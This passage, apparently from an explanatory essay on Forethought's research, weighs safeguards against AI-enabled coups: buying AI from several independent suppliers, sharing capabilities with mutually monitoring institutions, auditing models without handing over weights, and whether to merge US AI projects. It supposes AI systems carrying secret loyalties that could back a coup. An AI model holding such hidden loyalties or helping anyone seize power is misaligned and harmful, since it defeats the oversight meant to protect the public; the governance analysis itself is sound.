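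Armies could buy AI from several suppliers, so that if one supplier's systems were disloyal, the others' would resist them. This works only if the suppliers are independent, because their systems could all inherit the same secret loyalty if the suppliers used one company's AI to design them. Using more suppliers also makes it more likely that at least one supplier's systems are disloyal. The precaution is still worthwhile if the loyal systems can stop the disloyal ones, but a coup might succeed before they could intervene.

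A powerful leader might remove these safeguards. The researchers reply that a leader couldn't change some of them alone, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company. They also think many leaders would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts. Nobody can measure how many, but this is a good reason to introduce safeguards before anyone has such an opportunity.

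### The risk of sharing

The main objection to wider access is that each additional institution with a dangerous capability gives thieves another target and adds people who might misuse it. Forethought replies that there are options between one holder and public release, such as giving access to a few trusted institutions that could monitor each other's use. Denying access to everyone would be safe only if nobody could get around the restrictions, because the first person who did would be the only one with the capability.

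That reply is convincing for the first few institutions, because a second independent holder ends exclusive access. A two-hundredth holder would add little further protection against a coup but would still add a risk of theft. The institutions also must not all answer to the same person, since an AI safety institute and an army under one president's control would do little to stop that president from seizing power.

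Auditors can test a model over a monitored connection without receiving its weights, and the developer can cut them off if they misuse it. But an executive plotting a coup could cut them off too. Giving an outside institution its own copy of the weights would prevent this, but someone might steal the copy, and the institution would need enough chips to make good use of it. One compromise would let the developer suspend a suspicious user immediately but require an outside body's approval to cut off a whole institution.

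### One national project or several

Some people want the United States to merge its leading AI projects into one, and a congressional commission has called for something like a Manhattan Project for AI. A single project could have the government's best security, and thieves could not steal from a less careful rival instead. A merger would also end the race between American companies, so their staff might spend more time on safety. Pooling the chips might lengthen the country's lead over China and give it more time to pause at a dangerous stage.

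These benefits are uncertain. Forethought points out in its note on a single Western project that China might merge its own projects in response and that bureaucracy might slow the American one. Leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China. Competition can also help safety, because companies have reasons to examine each other's products and publish safety research.

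Merging competing AI companies into one project would make a coup easier. No equally advanced rival could check the project's models, and the government would depend on one supplier for its AI. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, and it would probably become closely tied to the president. The government could reduce these risks by licensing other companies to sell access to the models and letting courts and legislators oversee the project. But a later government could reverse these policies, whereas competing companies sell access because they need customers to survive.

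*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no side on whether AGI projects should merge, but proposes safeguards in case they do. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block important decisions, including the training of new models. Staff could object through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve their concerns. Such a process might have helped Frits Veerman when he warned about Khan. The project would also prepare for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

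Such a board would be more than an advisory committee, but Forethought doubts that any plan so far could stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it. The US government could also improve security without a merger by providing or requiring strong protection at several separate projects. This would reduce the risk of theft while preserving rivals with the skill to expose a disloyal model.
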